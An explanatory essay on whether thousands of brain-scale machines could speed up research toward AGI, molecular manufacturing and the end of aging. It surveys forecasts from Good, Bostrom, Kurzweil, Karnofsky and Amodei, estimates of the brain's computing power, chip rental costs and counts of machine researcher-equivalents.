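# Could thousands of brain-scale machines running around the clock accelerate AGI, molecular nanotechnology, or the end of aging?

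## What is the argument, and who has made it?

For more than sixty years, mathematicians, engineers and philosophers have argued that machines able to do research would greatly speed up science and technology. In one popular version of the argument, computing power keeps getting cheaper until a laboratory can buy thousands of brain-scale machines, meaning computers whose processing power matches an estimate of the human brain's. If those machines could think, they could work on hard problems day and night, and goals that now seem generations away might be reached within years.

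Supporters usually have three goals in mind. The first is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The second is molecular manufacturing, the strong sense of "molecular nanotechnology", which means using programmable machines to build products by placing molecules or atoms in designed positions. The third is the end of aging, which means medical control of aging good enough that the risk of death no longer rises as people get older. Only slowing aging would be a lesser achievement, though still a very large one.

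### The premises

In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Hardware with the processing power of a human brain becomes cheap.
2. Software makes that hardware think as well as a capable human researcher.
3. The owners can copy the software onto as many machines as they can afford, and the machines never rest.
4. What holds back hard research is mainly a shortage of skilled thinking.
5. So thousands of such machines would make research progress much faster.

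Premise 1 is about hardware and premise 2 is about software. Premise 3 involves both, because software can be copied but the number of copies that can run depends on the number of machines. Premise 4 is about research, and no advance in computing can make it true. The conclusion also depends on the often unstated assumption that a thousand researchers solve a hard problem much faster than a hundred do.

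Having cheap hardware does not mean having the software to run on it. A transhumanist *FAQ* from 1998 illustrates this by noting that speeding up a dog's brain, by any amount, would not make it equivalent to a human brain.

The argument is also somewhat circular about AGI, which is one of its goals, because machines that think as well as capable researchers in every field would already be AGI, or close to it. The argument avoids this circularity only if something short of AGI can do useful AI research, so that partial success in software helps achieve the rest.

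### From Good to Amodei

The oldest version of the argument depends little on the number of machines. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) imagined a machine good enough to design a better one, and expected people to hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines from then on. His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. The result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion", a large acceleration of AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research.

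Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build this machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did. A likely reason is that, as he wrote, designing it would require people to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. He could offer only a theory of how groups of brain cells might store meaning, which leaves premise 2 open. He also did not settle how much each round of redesign would gain over the one before. Eliezer Yudkowsky still called this an open problem decades later in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

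K. Eric Drexler tied AI to molecular manufacturing in *Engines of Creation* (1986). In a chapter on thinking machines, he separated "technical AI", which solves engineering problems, from "social AI", which deals with people in a human way, and argued that automated engineering needs only the technical kind. Automated engineering would speed up the design of new devices, including molecular machines, which could then build much better computers. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, traces the same idea to a 1987 briefing: better fabrication speeds up design, and better design speeds up fabrication. Its example of the link is the memristor, a nanoscale circuit component that is mathematically somewhat like a neuron and so might be used in brain-like computers. Such a loop amplifies progress once both halves work, but it can't be used to predict when either will start working.

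The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) predicted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that cheap machines would match the brain's computing power in the 2020s. He also held that AI improves as fast as researchers get faster computers, which comes close to treating premise 2 as a by-product of premise 1.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) considered hardware and software separately. He estimated that the brain performs between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second and expected the best supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008. For the software, he suggested that programmers imitate the brain's basic learning principles and let the machine learn as a child does. He thought this might not take long, partly because of animal experiments. When researchers redirected visual signals in newborn ferrets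 to the region of cortex that normally handles sound, that region became sensitive to visual features. If most of the brain's skills come from general learning rules rather than inborn wiring, neuroscientists have less to work out. Bostrom made what he called "a wild guess" that they would know enough in about fifteen years.

He also stated the copying premise early and clearly. A human expert's skill dies with the expert, and the next student has to start again. If one AI became eminent in a field, later AIs could load its program and perform at the same level without new training. Even without further software progress, he added, an AI would think twice as fast whenever hardware speed doubled.

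Bostrom's later postscripts to the paper show hardware advancing without a matching advance in software. In October 2005 he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L, at 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, had passed the lower estimate of the brain's computing power, but he reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. This did not refute his argument, because the higher estimate was still far off and he had allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get machines of that class. In 2008 he explained that he had meant to present a case for superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and that, all things considered, he put the chance of it arriving by 2033 below 50 percent. In a related paper, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, he called human-level computing power almost certain well before 2050 and conceded that the software problem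 is harder to analyse rigorously.

Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), combined all three goals in a single forecast. He expected machine intelligence to match the range and subtlety of human intelligence within a quarter of a century, then far surpass it, partly because machines can share what they know instantly. Intelligent nanorobots in people's bodies and brains would follow, along with "vastly extended longevity". *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, includes a passage in which he calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and the software of intelligence "even more critical". He expected that software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, so critics are unfair when they sometimes read him as thinking faster chips were enough. The forecast is weakest in how it bundles the goals, because computing power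 has a long record of steady exponential growth to extrapolate from, while neither molecular machinery nor the treatment of aging has anything comparable.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, restated the argument in economic terms in 2021. In *The Duplicator*, he asks what would happen if people could make instant copies of themselves. In the growth models he relies on, more people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. That loop broke when richer societies began to have fewer children, and copying would restore it.

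Karnofsky's worked example begins with 100 people who produce 100 units of goods a year. Making one new copy of a person takes 10 units, and new ideas raise everyone's productivity by 5 percent a year. The population grows by 10 percent in the first year. In the second year each person produces 1.05 units, so the population grows by 10.5 percent. Because the growth rate itself keeps rising, the model ends in an explosion, unlike ordinary exponential growth. He suggests that an economy which now doubles every few decades could double every year or even every month, until it ran into physical limits. He notes in a footnote that this depends on the number of minds growing faster than new ideas get harder to find.

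In a companion post, *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky replaces the duplicator with AI. He describes a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, meaning AI systems that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He thinks systems narrower than AGI could do this, and that they would not have to be smarter than people. If they were only as good as humans at making more such systems, they could still speed up progress because they could be copied. This version of the argument is the closest to the picture of thousands of machines because it relies on the number of systems.

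Karnofsky left the question of timing to later posts, and his definition does not specify how large the speed-up would be. In his sketch of how such a system might work, its possible "moves" include downloading papers, adding notes to a file, and designing experiments and manufacturing processes. These are all desk work, so someone or something else would still have to carry out the experiments.

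Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the most detailed recent version of the argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He dislikes the term AGI and instead writes of "powerful AI", by which he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment through a computer. He says the computers used to train it could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies could work separately or together. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His version includes premises 1 to 3, with millions of machine researchers instead of thousands.

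Amodei guesses that such a country would give biologists the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes a certain time. He counts these years from the arrival of powerful AI and sets aside the question of when that will be. He calls his predictions guesses and acknowledges that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise their technology's benefits. *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published early in 2026, copies the definition from the earlier essay. Fortune (2026) reported that he now thought such systems might appear within one to two years.

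### Why the three goals are different tests

The same thousand machine researchers could do very well at one of the three goals and poorly at another, because the fields differ in how quickly researchers learn whether an idea is right.

AI research happens mostly inside computers. A machine researcher can change a training method, run it and see the result without waiting for anything to grow or react. Karnofsky uses the example of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go with nearly ideal feedback. It plays against itself, starting with random moves, and each finished game is used to adjust it slightly towards moves that win. Most questions in AI research have no score as clear as a won game, and large training runs occupy expensive computers for a long time. Still, the experiments run on the same kind of equipment that the machine researchers would.

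The tools that molecular manufacturing would need don't exist. A program can simulate a molecular gear, but someone has to make the gear to learn whether it turns. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes Drexler's 1992 technical plan for a factory that would take in small organic molecules in solution and produce an object of about one kilogram in about an hour. In ten stages, progressively larger machines would assemble progressively larger components. Nobody has built such a factory, so early feedback has to come from ordinary chemistry and microscopy, at whatever speed those allow. Progress could speed up sharply if the first tools worked, because they might help to make the next ones.

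Aging is slow by nature. Amodei notes that experiments on cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months or more, and studies of long-term outcomes in people can take decades. If a company began giving a new drug to fifty-year-olds tomorrow, it would take about thirty years to observe the drug's effect on their death rate at eighty. Faster thinking might produce a better drug, or a measurement that predicts the outcome early, but doctors would still have to check that measurement against people who had grown old.

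It is also easy to confuse slowing aging with ending it. Amodei suggests that a century's worth of compressed progress might double the human lifespan to about 150 years, which could count as only slower aging by the definition above. He adds that people might then reach "escape velocity", where medicine extends lives long enough for most people alive today to live as long as they want, but he says there is no guarantee that this is biologically possible.

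The main objection to the argument is to premise 4, because a shortage of thinking may not be what limits research. Amodei gives the analogy of an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little from more pilots. Research may likewise be limited by slow experiments, missing data or legal restrictions. A thousand tireless researchers in a field short of laboratory results would mostly produce untested proposals. Karnofsky, by contrast, considers the scarcity of minds the bottleneck. Amodei takes a position in between, expecting other shortages to hold machine researchers back heavily at first, until the researchers find ways around many of them, for instance by inventing cell experiments that answer questions which now require live animals.

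## How much computing matches a brain, and what does it cost?

Premise 1 of the argument, that hardware as powerful as a human brain becomes cheap, depends on two numbers: the brain's processing power and the price of a computer that matches it. Researchers usually measure processing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which are arithmetic steps such as addition and multiplication. A brain doesn't do arithmetic this way, so nobody can measure its FLOP/s directly, and researchers instead estimate how many a computer would need to do the brain's job. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* surveys these estimates, which range from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP/s.

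### Counting synapses, scaling up the eye, measuring traffic

Brain cells called neurons send each other electrical pulses, or spikes, across connections called synapses. The most common way to estimate the whole brain's computing is to multiply the number of synapses by the average rate of spikes and by the amount of arithmetic needed to represent each spike's effect.

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, put the most weight on this method. The brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and he thinks a typical neuron spikes between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> spikes arrive at synapses every second (Carlsmith 2020, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*). A simple model needs about one operation per arrival, and he allows up to 100 in case the real process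 is more complicated, which gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. He expects that range to cover learning and the brain's slower chemical signals.

Hans Moravec started from the eye instead. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eyeball, does a job that engineers had already programmed robots to do. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, reasoned as follows:

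1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second.

Instructions and FLOPs are different units. Katja Grace of AI Impacts converted Moravec's figure to about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s.

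The second and third steps are both open to challenge. Carlsmith points out that the retina also anticipates moving objects and adapts to changes in light. Estimates based on newer neural network models that predict the retina's output put the retina alone at 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. The scaling factor could be from a thousand to a million, depending on whether it is based on volume, energy use, neuron count or synapse count. Together, these ranges would put the whole brain at 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats this only as weak evidence for a higher figure, because the models may use far more arithmetic than the job requires.

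A third method is based on communication between parts of the brain. Large computers often spend more effort moving data than calculating with it, and the brain also devotes much of its energy and mass to carrying signals. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a supercomputer test that counts "traversed edges per second" (TEPS), or how many links in a large network a machine can follow each second. If each spike crossing a synapse counts as one link, the brain performs 18 to 640 trillion TEPS. The fastest machine on the test's November 2014 list reached about 23 trillion. Supercomputers tend to have a steady ratio of TEPS to FLOP/s. Applying that ratio to the brain gives roughly 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, though nobody knows whether it holds for brains.

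Physics also suggests a loose upper limit on the computing needed to match a brain. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. Carlsmith calculates that an ideal computer with that much power could do at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> ordinary FLOP/s. Matching the brain might take more, since its operations may erase fewer bits than a computer's. Still, he puts the chance that it takes more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s below 10 percent, and thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> is enough, given the right software.

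### Why the answers are so far apart

Much of the spread comes from people answering different questions. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2008 roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked what it would take to run a copy of a particular brain. Their answer depends on how much biological detail the copy has to include. If modeling populations of neurons is enough, the copy has 10<sup>13</sup> connections that each need one operation a hundred times a second, or 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. If it must track the electrical state of every small segment of every neuron, it has 10<sup>15</sup> segments that each need a thousand operations ten thousand times a second, or 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s. Tracking single molecules would take 10<sup>43</sup> FLOP/s.

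| Source | What the computer has to do | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Match the brain's overall behaviour, scaled up from the retina | about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Carlsmith | Do the brain's tasks, estimated from spikes and synapses | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> |
| AI Impacts | Match the brain's internal communication | about 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Copy a brain as populations of neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> |
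| Sandberg and Bostrom | Copy a brain as a network of spiking neurons | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Copy the electrical state of each segment of each neuron | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Copy the small molecules involved in metabolism as well | 10<sup>25</sup> |

Participants in the roadmap's workshop found the levels at 10<sup>18</sup>, 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> most plausible for a working copy. Someone who only wants a machine that can do research can ignore most of that detail. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, notes that a laptop multiplies numbers vastly faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator. Similarly, rough imitations of the Super Nintendo, a game console from 1990, ran well on PCs of the 1990s, but a programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly struggled to do so on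 a PC with a clock a thousand times faster than the console's.

The comparison only helps people who know what the brain is calculating. Someone who knows what a calculator does can reproduce its results without simulating its transistors. Neuroscientists don't know what most of the brain is calculating, and the high estimates are partly a result of that. They show how much computing it might take to copy the brain without understanding it.

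Even people asking the same question use different numbers. In an older estimate that Sandberg and Bostrom list, Bostrom assumed that signals pass 100 times a second, which is at least a hundred times Carlsmith's rate. Byrnes instead reduces the spike count, allows one operation per spike, and concludes that 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s is more than enough. He gives a 75 percent chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run a human-level AI at human speed, once programmers had spent a few years making the software efficient. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus at the time was 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Byrnes suggests that the forecasters may have assumed no big improvements in software.

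The argument about thousands of machine researchers depends on Carlsmith's question of how much computing it takes to do the brain's tasks. His best guess of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is a reasonable working figure, as long as we keep in mind that it could be a hundred times too high or too low.

### The price of 5,000 brains

Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip released in 2022, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic that AI programs use, which matches the working figure for one brain. Rents vary by cloud company and contract, but many companies charged between $2 and $4 an hour in 2025. At an assumed $3 an hour, running one chip for all 8,760 hours in a year would cost about $26,000, less than the salary of most researchers. The table shows the cost of running 5,000 of them.

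| FLOP/s per brain | H100 chips for 5,000 brains | Rent for one year | Maximum power of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 50 | $1.3 million | 35 kilowatts |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 5,000 | $131 million | 3.5 megawatts |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 500,000 | $13 billion | 350 megawatts |

A university department could afford the machines if the low estimate is right, but only the largest companies and governments could if the high one is. The same number of human brains would use 100 kilowatts in total.

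Prices from 2020 give a similar result for the middle row. Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), quotes about $10,000 for a V100, an earlier Nvidia chip that does up to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. By the middle estimate, ten V100s match one brain, so matching 5,000 brains takes 50,000 chips, which cost $500 million. Over five years of use, that is $100 million a year before electricity. A large company has therefore been able to afford thousands of brain-scale machines, by this estimate, since at least 2020.

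These sums leave out memory, which could matter more than arithmetic. Moravec assumed that each synapse stores about one byte, so a brain with 100 trillion synapses would hold 100 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding one such brain would take 1,250 of them. The yearly bill for 5,000 brains would then rise from $131 million to about $164 billion. Engineers could keep most of the data in cheaper, slower storage, but a program that needed all of it many times a second would spend most of its time waiting for data. But Byrnes argues that what a brain has learned amounts to at most about 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, which fits easily on one chip.

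In 2005, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network with 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, as many as in a human brain, on a cluster of 27 ordinary processors. He didn't have the roughly 10,000 terabytes needed to store the connections, so his program regenerated them each time it needed them. The cluster took 50 days to simulate one second of activity.

### How the old forecasts turned out

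In April 2015, *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (Grace, 2015) priced computing at about $100 an hour for 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. At that price, hardware matching the brain cost about $3 an hour by Moravec's estimate and $1,000 an hour by Ray Kurzweil's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup>. Hardware for the three levels that the roadmap's workshop favoured cost $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour.

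Grace then estimated when each of these would cost $100 an hour, a price at which a machine might compete with a well-paid person. She assumed that prices would keep falling tenfold every four years. Computing that matched Kurzweil's estimate of the brain would reach $100 an hour in about 2019, and the three detailed copies would reach it in 2027, 2043 and 2055.

At $3 an hour for an H100, a machine that matches Kurzweil's estimate of the brain now costs $30 an hour, which is below Grace's threshold. The 10<sup>18</sup> version costs about $3,000 an hour and would have to get 30 times cheaper to meet the 2027 date. Prices have fallen more slowly than Grace assumed. On her trend, 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would cost about 18 cents an hour in 2026 instead of $3. Some of the difference may arise because her trend is for the price of hardware, while the rent also covers electricity, buildings and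 profit. Chips newer than the H100 also give more arithmetic for the money. But the H100's figure is for low-precision arithmetic, which makes computing look cheaper in this comparison.

Sandberg and Bostrom also forecast when a $1 million computer would reach 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s: in 2019 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers, or in 2042 if they followed the trend for ordinary computers. By Carlsmith's prices, $1 million bought about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s in 2020, about a hundredth of what the supercomputer trend had predicted for 2019.

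In *The Brain of a New Machine*, Versace and Chandler (2010) described MoNETA, software that they were designing at Boston University for a brain-inspired chip under development at HP, with money from the US military's research agency. They argued that new hardware was needed because an ordinary computer keeps its memory and processor apart, so updating one simulated synapse means sending a signal several centimetres to memory. A single rat neuron can have 8,000 synapses, and a brain has millions or billions of neurons. In a brain, storage and processing happen in the same place, and memristors were supposed to give HP's chip the same advantage.

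Versace and Chandler promised that powerful brainlike systems would run on cheap, widely available hardware within five years, though they weren't sure how brainlike. No such system existed by the end of 2015 because the software was missing, even though the hardware was already cheap by some estimates, such as Grace's $3 an hour. Versace and Chandler were also wrong about where progress would come from. They wrote that a decade of rapidly growing computing power had brought AI no closer, and that real AI was impractical on conventional machines. The language models of the 2020s run on digital chips that still fetch their data from separate memory, and they owe much of their ability to the amount of computing used to train them.

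### Machines that imitate brains

Engineers have kept building neuromorphic computers, whose chips imitate neurons and keep memory close to processing. Hala Point, which Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in 2024, has up to 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws at most 2,600 watts, about as much as an electric kettle. Intel says the machine can run all of them 20 times faster than a brain runs its own. In 2025, Zhejiang University in China announced Darwin Monkey, which has more than 2 billion artificial neurons and draws about 2,000 watts. Its builders used it to run a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

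Hala Point and Darwin Monkey both use very little electricity for their size, which would make it easier to run thousands of them. But a human brain has about 40 times as many neurons as Darwin Monkey, and an artificial neuron is far simpler than a real one. Hala Point is a research prototype for testing efficient ways to compute. Darwin Monkey's most familiar skills came from a language model trained on conventional chips.

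Simulations on ordinary supercomputers can be larger or more realistic, but they are slow. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported simulating 86 billion simplified neurons, about as many as a person has, on 14,012 graphics chips. The simulation ran dozens of times slower than real time. It reproduced patterns seen in scans of people at rest and responded to input in a visual task. In 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers simulated a whole mouse cortex in much finer detail, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Their model, which did not learn from experience, took about 32 seconds to simulate each second of mouse time on Fugaku, a supercomputer that draws up to about 30 megawatts.

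More computing would make these simulations faster, but it wouldn't make them think. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an essay that draws on a 2025 review of the field, divides the remaining work into scanning a brain and building a functional model of what its parts do, neither of which is useful without the other. In 2024 scientists published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but no comparable diagram exists for a human brain.

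### When software arrives last

By Carlsmith's best guess, brain-scale hardware has existed since at least May 2008, when Roadrunner, a supercomputer that cost about $100 million, reached 1.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. No software of the time could do a researcher's job on it, and AI systems that can carry out substantial pieces of research came well over a decade later. The hardware therefore came before the software, unless the brain's true requirement is near the top of the range or above it.

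People have long disputed whether hardware also helps to produce the software. Hanson and Moravec (1998) debated Moravec's view that faster machines set the pace of AI. Moravec argued that most human intuitive intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous computing power and knowledge. Robin Hanson, an economist, asked whether, on Moravec's view, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest would speed up progress.

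Machine learning has since made Moravec's position easier to defend. Carlsmith notes that training turns computing power and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand. But training takes far more computing than running the finished program. One image-recognition network needs about 10<sup>10</sup> operations to classify a picture and took about a billion times as many to train. A laboratory might own enough hardware to run a brain-like program years before it could afford to train one.

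Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the common argument that cheap hardware will lead to human-level AI within a couple of decades, and worked out what follows if software comes late. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of their talk, Sandberg (2010) called the growth of hardware plausible but considered the step from hardware to software the weak part of the argument. Since 1970, computing capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. Faster machines had helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software had often produced bigger jumps.

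They then compared two cases. If hardware is the limit, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can barely afford a big enough computer, and they will have little money left for extra copies. After that, the AI workforce can grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. If software is the limit, hardware keeps getting cheaper while researchers search for the missing ideas, and by the time they find them, computers are much better than one AI needs. The owners can use this surplus, called a "hardware overhang", to immediately run many copies, or to run a few copies very fast. Salamon (2011) also argued that if software is the limit, the first human-level systems may be able to think much faster than people from the start.

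Sandberg concluded that people who are optimistic about software should expect an early and fairly gradual change, while pessimists should expect a late and sudden one. He found it hard to make a coherent case for a change that is both late and smooth. He also thought a sudden change would be more dangerous, because societies would have little time to prepare. The overhang matters to the argument about thousands of machines because it would make premise 3 true almost as soon as premise 2 was.

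Machine learning makes the two cases less distinct. Training the image-recognition network in ten days would take as much computing each second as classifying more than a thousand pictures. If people recognise about ten pictures a second, the computer that trained the network could then run more than a hundred copies of it at human speed. A laboratory that uses all its resources to train its first capable system therefore ends up with enough hardware to run many copies, even if hardware had been the limit.

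The size of an overhang depends on the software people write. Byrnes thinks that if he is right about gaming PCs, the world already has a huge surplus of suitable chips. The first human-level AI might instead be so inefficient that it barely runs on the largest computer available. Byrnes doubts this, because researchers do far more experiments on small computers than on giant ones, and a small group might find the better method first. If the first AI is that inefficient, though, the price of a brain-scale machine is a poor guide to what the first machine researchers would cost to run.

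## How many human researchers would thousands of such machines equal?

If a laboratory had 5,000 brain-scale machines, and software that let each one think as well as a capable researcher, it would do the work of more than 5,000 human researchers, because machines can work longer hours than people and may think faster. The laboratory could also copy its best machine researcher instead of training new ones, and later versions might think better than any person. Of these four advantages, longer hours are the easiest to quantify.

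### Working around the clock

A year has 8,760 hours, and a person with a full-time job works about 2,000 of them. A machine running around the clock works about 4.4 times as many hours, so 5,000 machines with human speed and skill would do the work of about 22,000 full-time human researchers, or 22,000 "researcher-equivalents". Each researcher-equivalent would cost about $6,000 a year at 2025 chip rental prices, assuming the middle estimate of the brain's processing power.

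The factor of 4.4 is approximate. If the machines were out of service a tenth of the time, it would fall to 3.9. But scientists also spend many of their 2,000 hours on teaching, meetings and grant applications. If only half their time goes to research, one machine running around the clock does as much research as almost nine people.

UNESCO's 2021 science report put the number of full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide at about 8.9 million in 2018. Another 22,000 would add a quarter of one percent, which would make little difference if the laboratory spread them over all of science, but they would matter much more in a single industry or small field. In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) guessed that all the companies building the most advanced AI had about 10,000 employees between them, not all of them researchers. If one such company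 had 2,000 researchers, adding the machines would multiply its research workforce by twelve. A small field with 500 researchers would have 45 times as many, although its progress might speed up by much less than that.

### Copying, and what is worth copying

Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that people can copy an AI system's memory along with its code, so each copy starts with everything the original has learned. Copies with the same structure can also pool what they learn later. Each works on a different problem, and the owners average the resulting changes in the copies' internal settings so that every copy benefits from all the work. This sharing has limits, because a record of someone else's decisions doesn't always contain enough information to teach a system to make good decisions itself.

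How useful 5,000 copies would be depends on how capable the original is. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and 5,000 median people would not make a good physics institute. They do expect the first such system to be far better than people at many particular tasks, as AI models already are. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers can't replace one genius. If that is right, a headcount overstates what machines just below the necessary level could do and understates what machines above the best human level could do.

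### Counting tokens

The figure of 22,000 depends on a disputed estimate of the brain's processing power. Language models allow another way to count researchers, based on tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads or writes. The estimated number of equivalent researchers is the number of tokens a company's computers generate in a day, divided by the number needed for one researcher's daily work.

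In a supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. They equate a researcher's day with 500,000 tokens, the average that models wrote during runs of up to eight hours on a set of AI research tasks. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. They think a researcher's day could take ten times as many tokens or a tenth as many, so their range is 2 million to 200 million.

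They took the method from Denain and colleagues, who estimated OpenAI's daily output of tokens in two ways. First, they estimated that OpenAI was running models on the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips, which could do about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day. They thought GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, needed 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, which gives very roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. Second, they multiplied about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day by 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for other customers, which gives 20 trillion. They combined the two estimates and settled on 19 trillion.

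They also estimated a person's daily tokens in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. But when GPT-5 did software tasks that take a person an hour, it typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, or 800,000 to 8 million over the same eight hours. Their combined estimate had a median of 7 million "digital workers" and a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

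The table applies these figures for a researcher's day to OpenAI's 10<sup>13</sup> tokens. The last column scales the result down to 5,000 H100 chips, about one percent of the estimated 480,000.

| Tokens in a researcher's day | Where the figure comes from | Researchers at OpenAI's scale | Researchers on 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Chan and colleagues, low | 200 million | 2.1 million |
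| 240,000 | Human thinking speed | 42 million | 430,000 |
| 500,000 | Chan and colleagues, middle | 20 million | 210,000 |
| 5 million | Chan and colleagues, high | 2 million | 21,000 |
| 8 million | GPT-5 on software tasks, high | 1.3 million | 13,000 |

The middle row gives almost ten times as many researchers as the around-the-clock calculation because a language model does much less arithmetic than the brain does by most estimates. A person thinks at about eight tokens a second. GPT-5 would need at most 5 trillion operations a second to write that fast, which is half a percent of 10<sup>15</sup>, the usual best guess for a brain. One brain-scale machine could therefore run at least 200 copies of GPT-5 at that pace if it used all its processing power. In practice it would run fewer, since Denain and colleagues assume that chips running AI models reach only 5 to 30 percent of their rated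 speed.

These numbers don't measure a workforce that exists today. Denain and colleagues apply theirs only to tasks that AI models can already do. The 500,000 tokens are what models wrote in up to eight hours, which doesn't show that they did a good researcher's daily work. The tasks were also easier to define than most research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* contrasts adjusting a small language model, a job that a benchmark can test, with running five projects at once on a million lines of code and no clear criterion for success.

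In practice the number would be lower, because OpenAI uses most of this computing to serve customers, and giving all of it to research would mean switching off ChatGPT. A tenth of it would supply 2 million researchers by the middle estimate. AI agents, models that plan and carry out multi-step work with tools such as code and search, also use a lot of capacity rereading text. More than 85 percent of the tokens agents use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, come from text the system has already processed and stored, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Rereading stored text takes little arithmetic, but the text takes up scarce fast memory, which can reduce how many agents a chip runs at once.

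### Would an expert cost more to run?

Chan and colleagues assume in their count that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's. I'd most want to test this assumption in any such estimate, but the available evidence is indirect.

Genewein and colleagues warn that advanced AI might need much more computing, and that a large share of useful work might need the most advanced models. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used forecasts of memory-chip shipments to estimate how many AI chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027 and how many agents those chips could run. The chips could run about 1.9 billion agents at once with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a relatively cheap model. With the most capable models, they could run only 33 million to 171 million, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. These October 2026 estimates suggest that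 the most capable models need roughly 11 to 58 times as much hardware per agent.

If expert-level systems cost more than today's by a similar factor, the estimate of 20 million researchers would fall to between 350,000 and 1.8 million, still far more than any AI company employs. The cost would have to rise 4,000-fold to bring the number down to 5,000.

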